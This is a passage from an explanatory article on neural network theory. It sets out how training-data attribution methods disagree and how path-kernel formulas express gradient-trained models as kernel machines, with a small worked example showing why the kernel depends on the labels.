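Attribution methods also disagree with each other. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Methods from different groups (gradients, internal states, text embeddings and word overlap) agreed only weakly, and their agreement varied by task. Methods within the same group agreed only moderately on their rankings. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, June 2026) still called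 finding the training data that most influenced a language model's output "a fundamental open problem".

### Kernels along the training path

Some authors claim a link between networks and kernels that needs no great width at all. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, starts from the same equation for the changing output as the 2019 theorem but does not assume that the kernel stays constant. For squared loss, integrating the equation up to time T gives

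f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ K_t(x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − f_t(xᵢ)) dt,

where K_t is the empirical tangent kernel at time t. This holds for any differentiable model under gradient flow, whatever its width or architecture. Each training example contributes the total push it gave to the output at x. With a constant kernel and zero starting output, these contributions are the 0.953 and −0.560 of the two-point example.

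To write this in the form of a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel as the integral of K_t(x, xᵢ) over training. The coefficient of example i is its average error signal along the path, weighted by K_t(x, xᵢ). Because of this weighting, the coefficients depend on the test input x, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. Domingos acknowledges this difference but argues that the coefficients play a similar role.

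Domingos concludes that the formula "greatly ameliorates" the lack of interpretability in deep networks, because their weights are a superposition of training examples, each represented by its gradients. Domingos also concludes that the formula casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations, since gradient descent merely selects from the gradients of a function chosen in advance. But the formula is compatible with feature learning, because those gradients change as the weights change, and K_t can adapt to the labels during training. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026), which extends the formula, describes the kernel of practical networks as evolving and dependent on the data.

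Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, object that Domingos's formula is only approximate in practice because real training takes finite steps, and they derive an exact version. At each step, the weights move in a straight line whose direction depends on the training gradients at the start of the step. The output at x changes by the inner product of this movement and the average gradient at x along that line. Adding the changes from all the steps to the initial output gives the final output.

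In general, the result is a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. They combine into a single kernel machine if the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs stays constant throughout training. Bell and colleagues meet this condition for cross-entropy loss by treating the logarithms of the predicted probabilities as the network's outputs, which moves the changing part of the error into the kernel. They also require the network to start with the same output for every input, so they initialize the last layer's weights to zero.

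They checked the formula on a ReLU network with one hidden layer and three classes of simulated data, where it reproduced the network's outputs to within machine precision. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, they saved the weights after every training step and evaluated the test gradients at 200 points within each step. Using a single point per step, as in earlier approximations, gave visibly different predictions.

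In Bell and colleagues' simulated example, the kernel values did not follow ordinary distance, and examples near the boundaries between classes counted slightly more than others. They conclude that most contributions reflect an overall change in the network's internal representation rather than a match with particular examples. They also point out that the kernel is not unique. Replacing the straight line between two sets of weights with another path leaves the output the same but can change the kernel, and so change how the output is divided among the training examples.

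Guo and colleagues extend Domingos's formula to stochastic gradient descent, momentum, and the optimisers RMSprop and Adam. Their result describes the expected output over random batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. It doesn't cover ReLU because it assumes smoothness. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) adds a correction for the curvature of the loss.

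All these formulas describe a network after training. A small example shows why nobody can calculate a path kernel beforehand. The model f(x) = a·w·x has two weights, a and w, which both start at 0.5, and it is trained on the single input x = 1. The tangent kernel at that input is a² + w², which starts at 0.5. If the label is 1, both weights grow to 1 and the kernel ends at 2. If the label is 4, both weights grow to 2 and the kernel ends at 8. The kernel along the path therefore depends on the labels, and in larger networks also on the random starting weights and the order of the data, so one has to train the network to find the path.

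Writing a model as a kernel machine also proves less if one can construct the kernel only after training. Any function f can be written this way with the valid kernel K(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′), using a single training point x₁ at which f isn't zero and the coefficient 1/f(x₁). This formula reproduces every prediction without explaining any of them. Path kernels contain far more information because they record how each example affected training, but one still needs the trained network to construct them.

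The 2019 theorem is stronger in this respect, because one can calculate its kernel, and so what the network will learn, before training begins.
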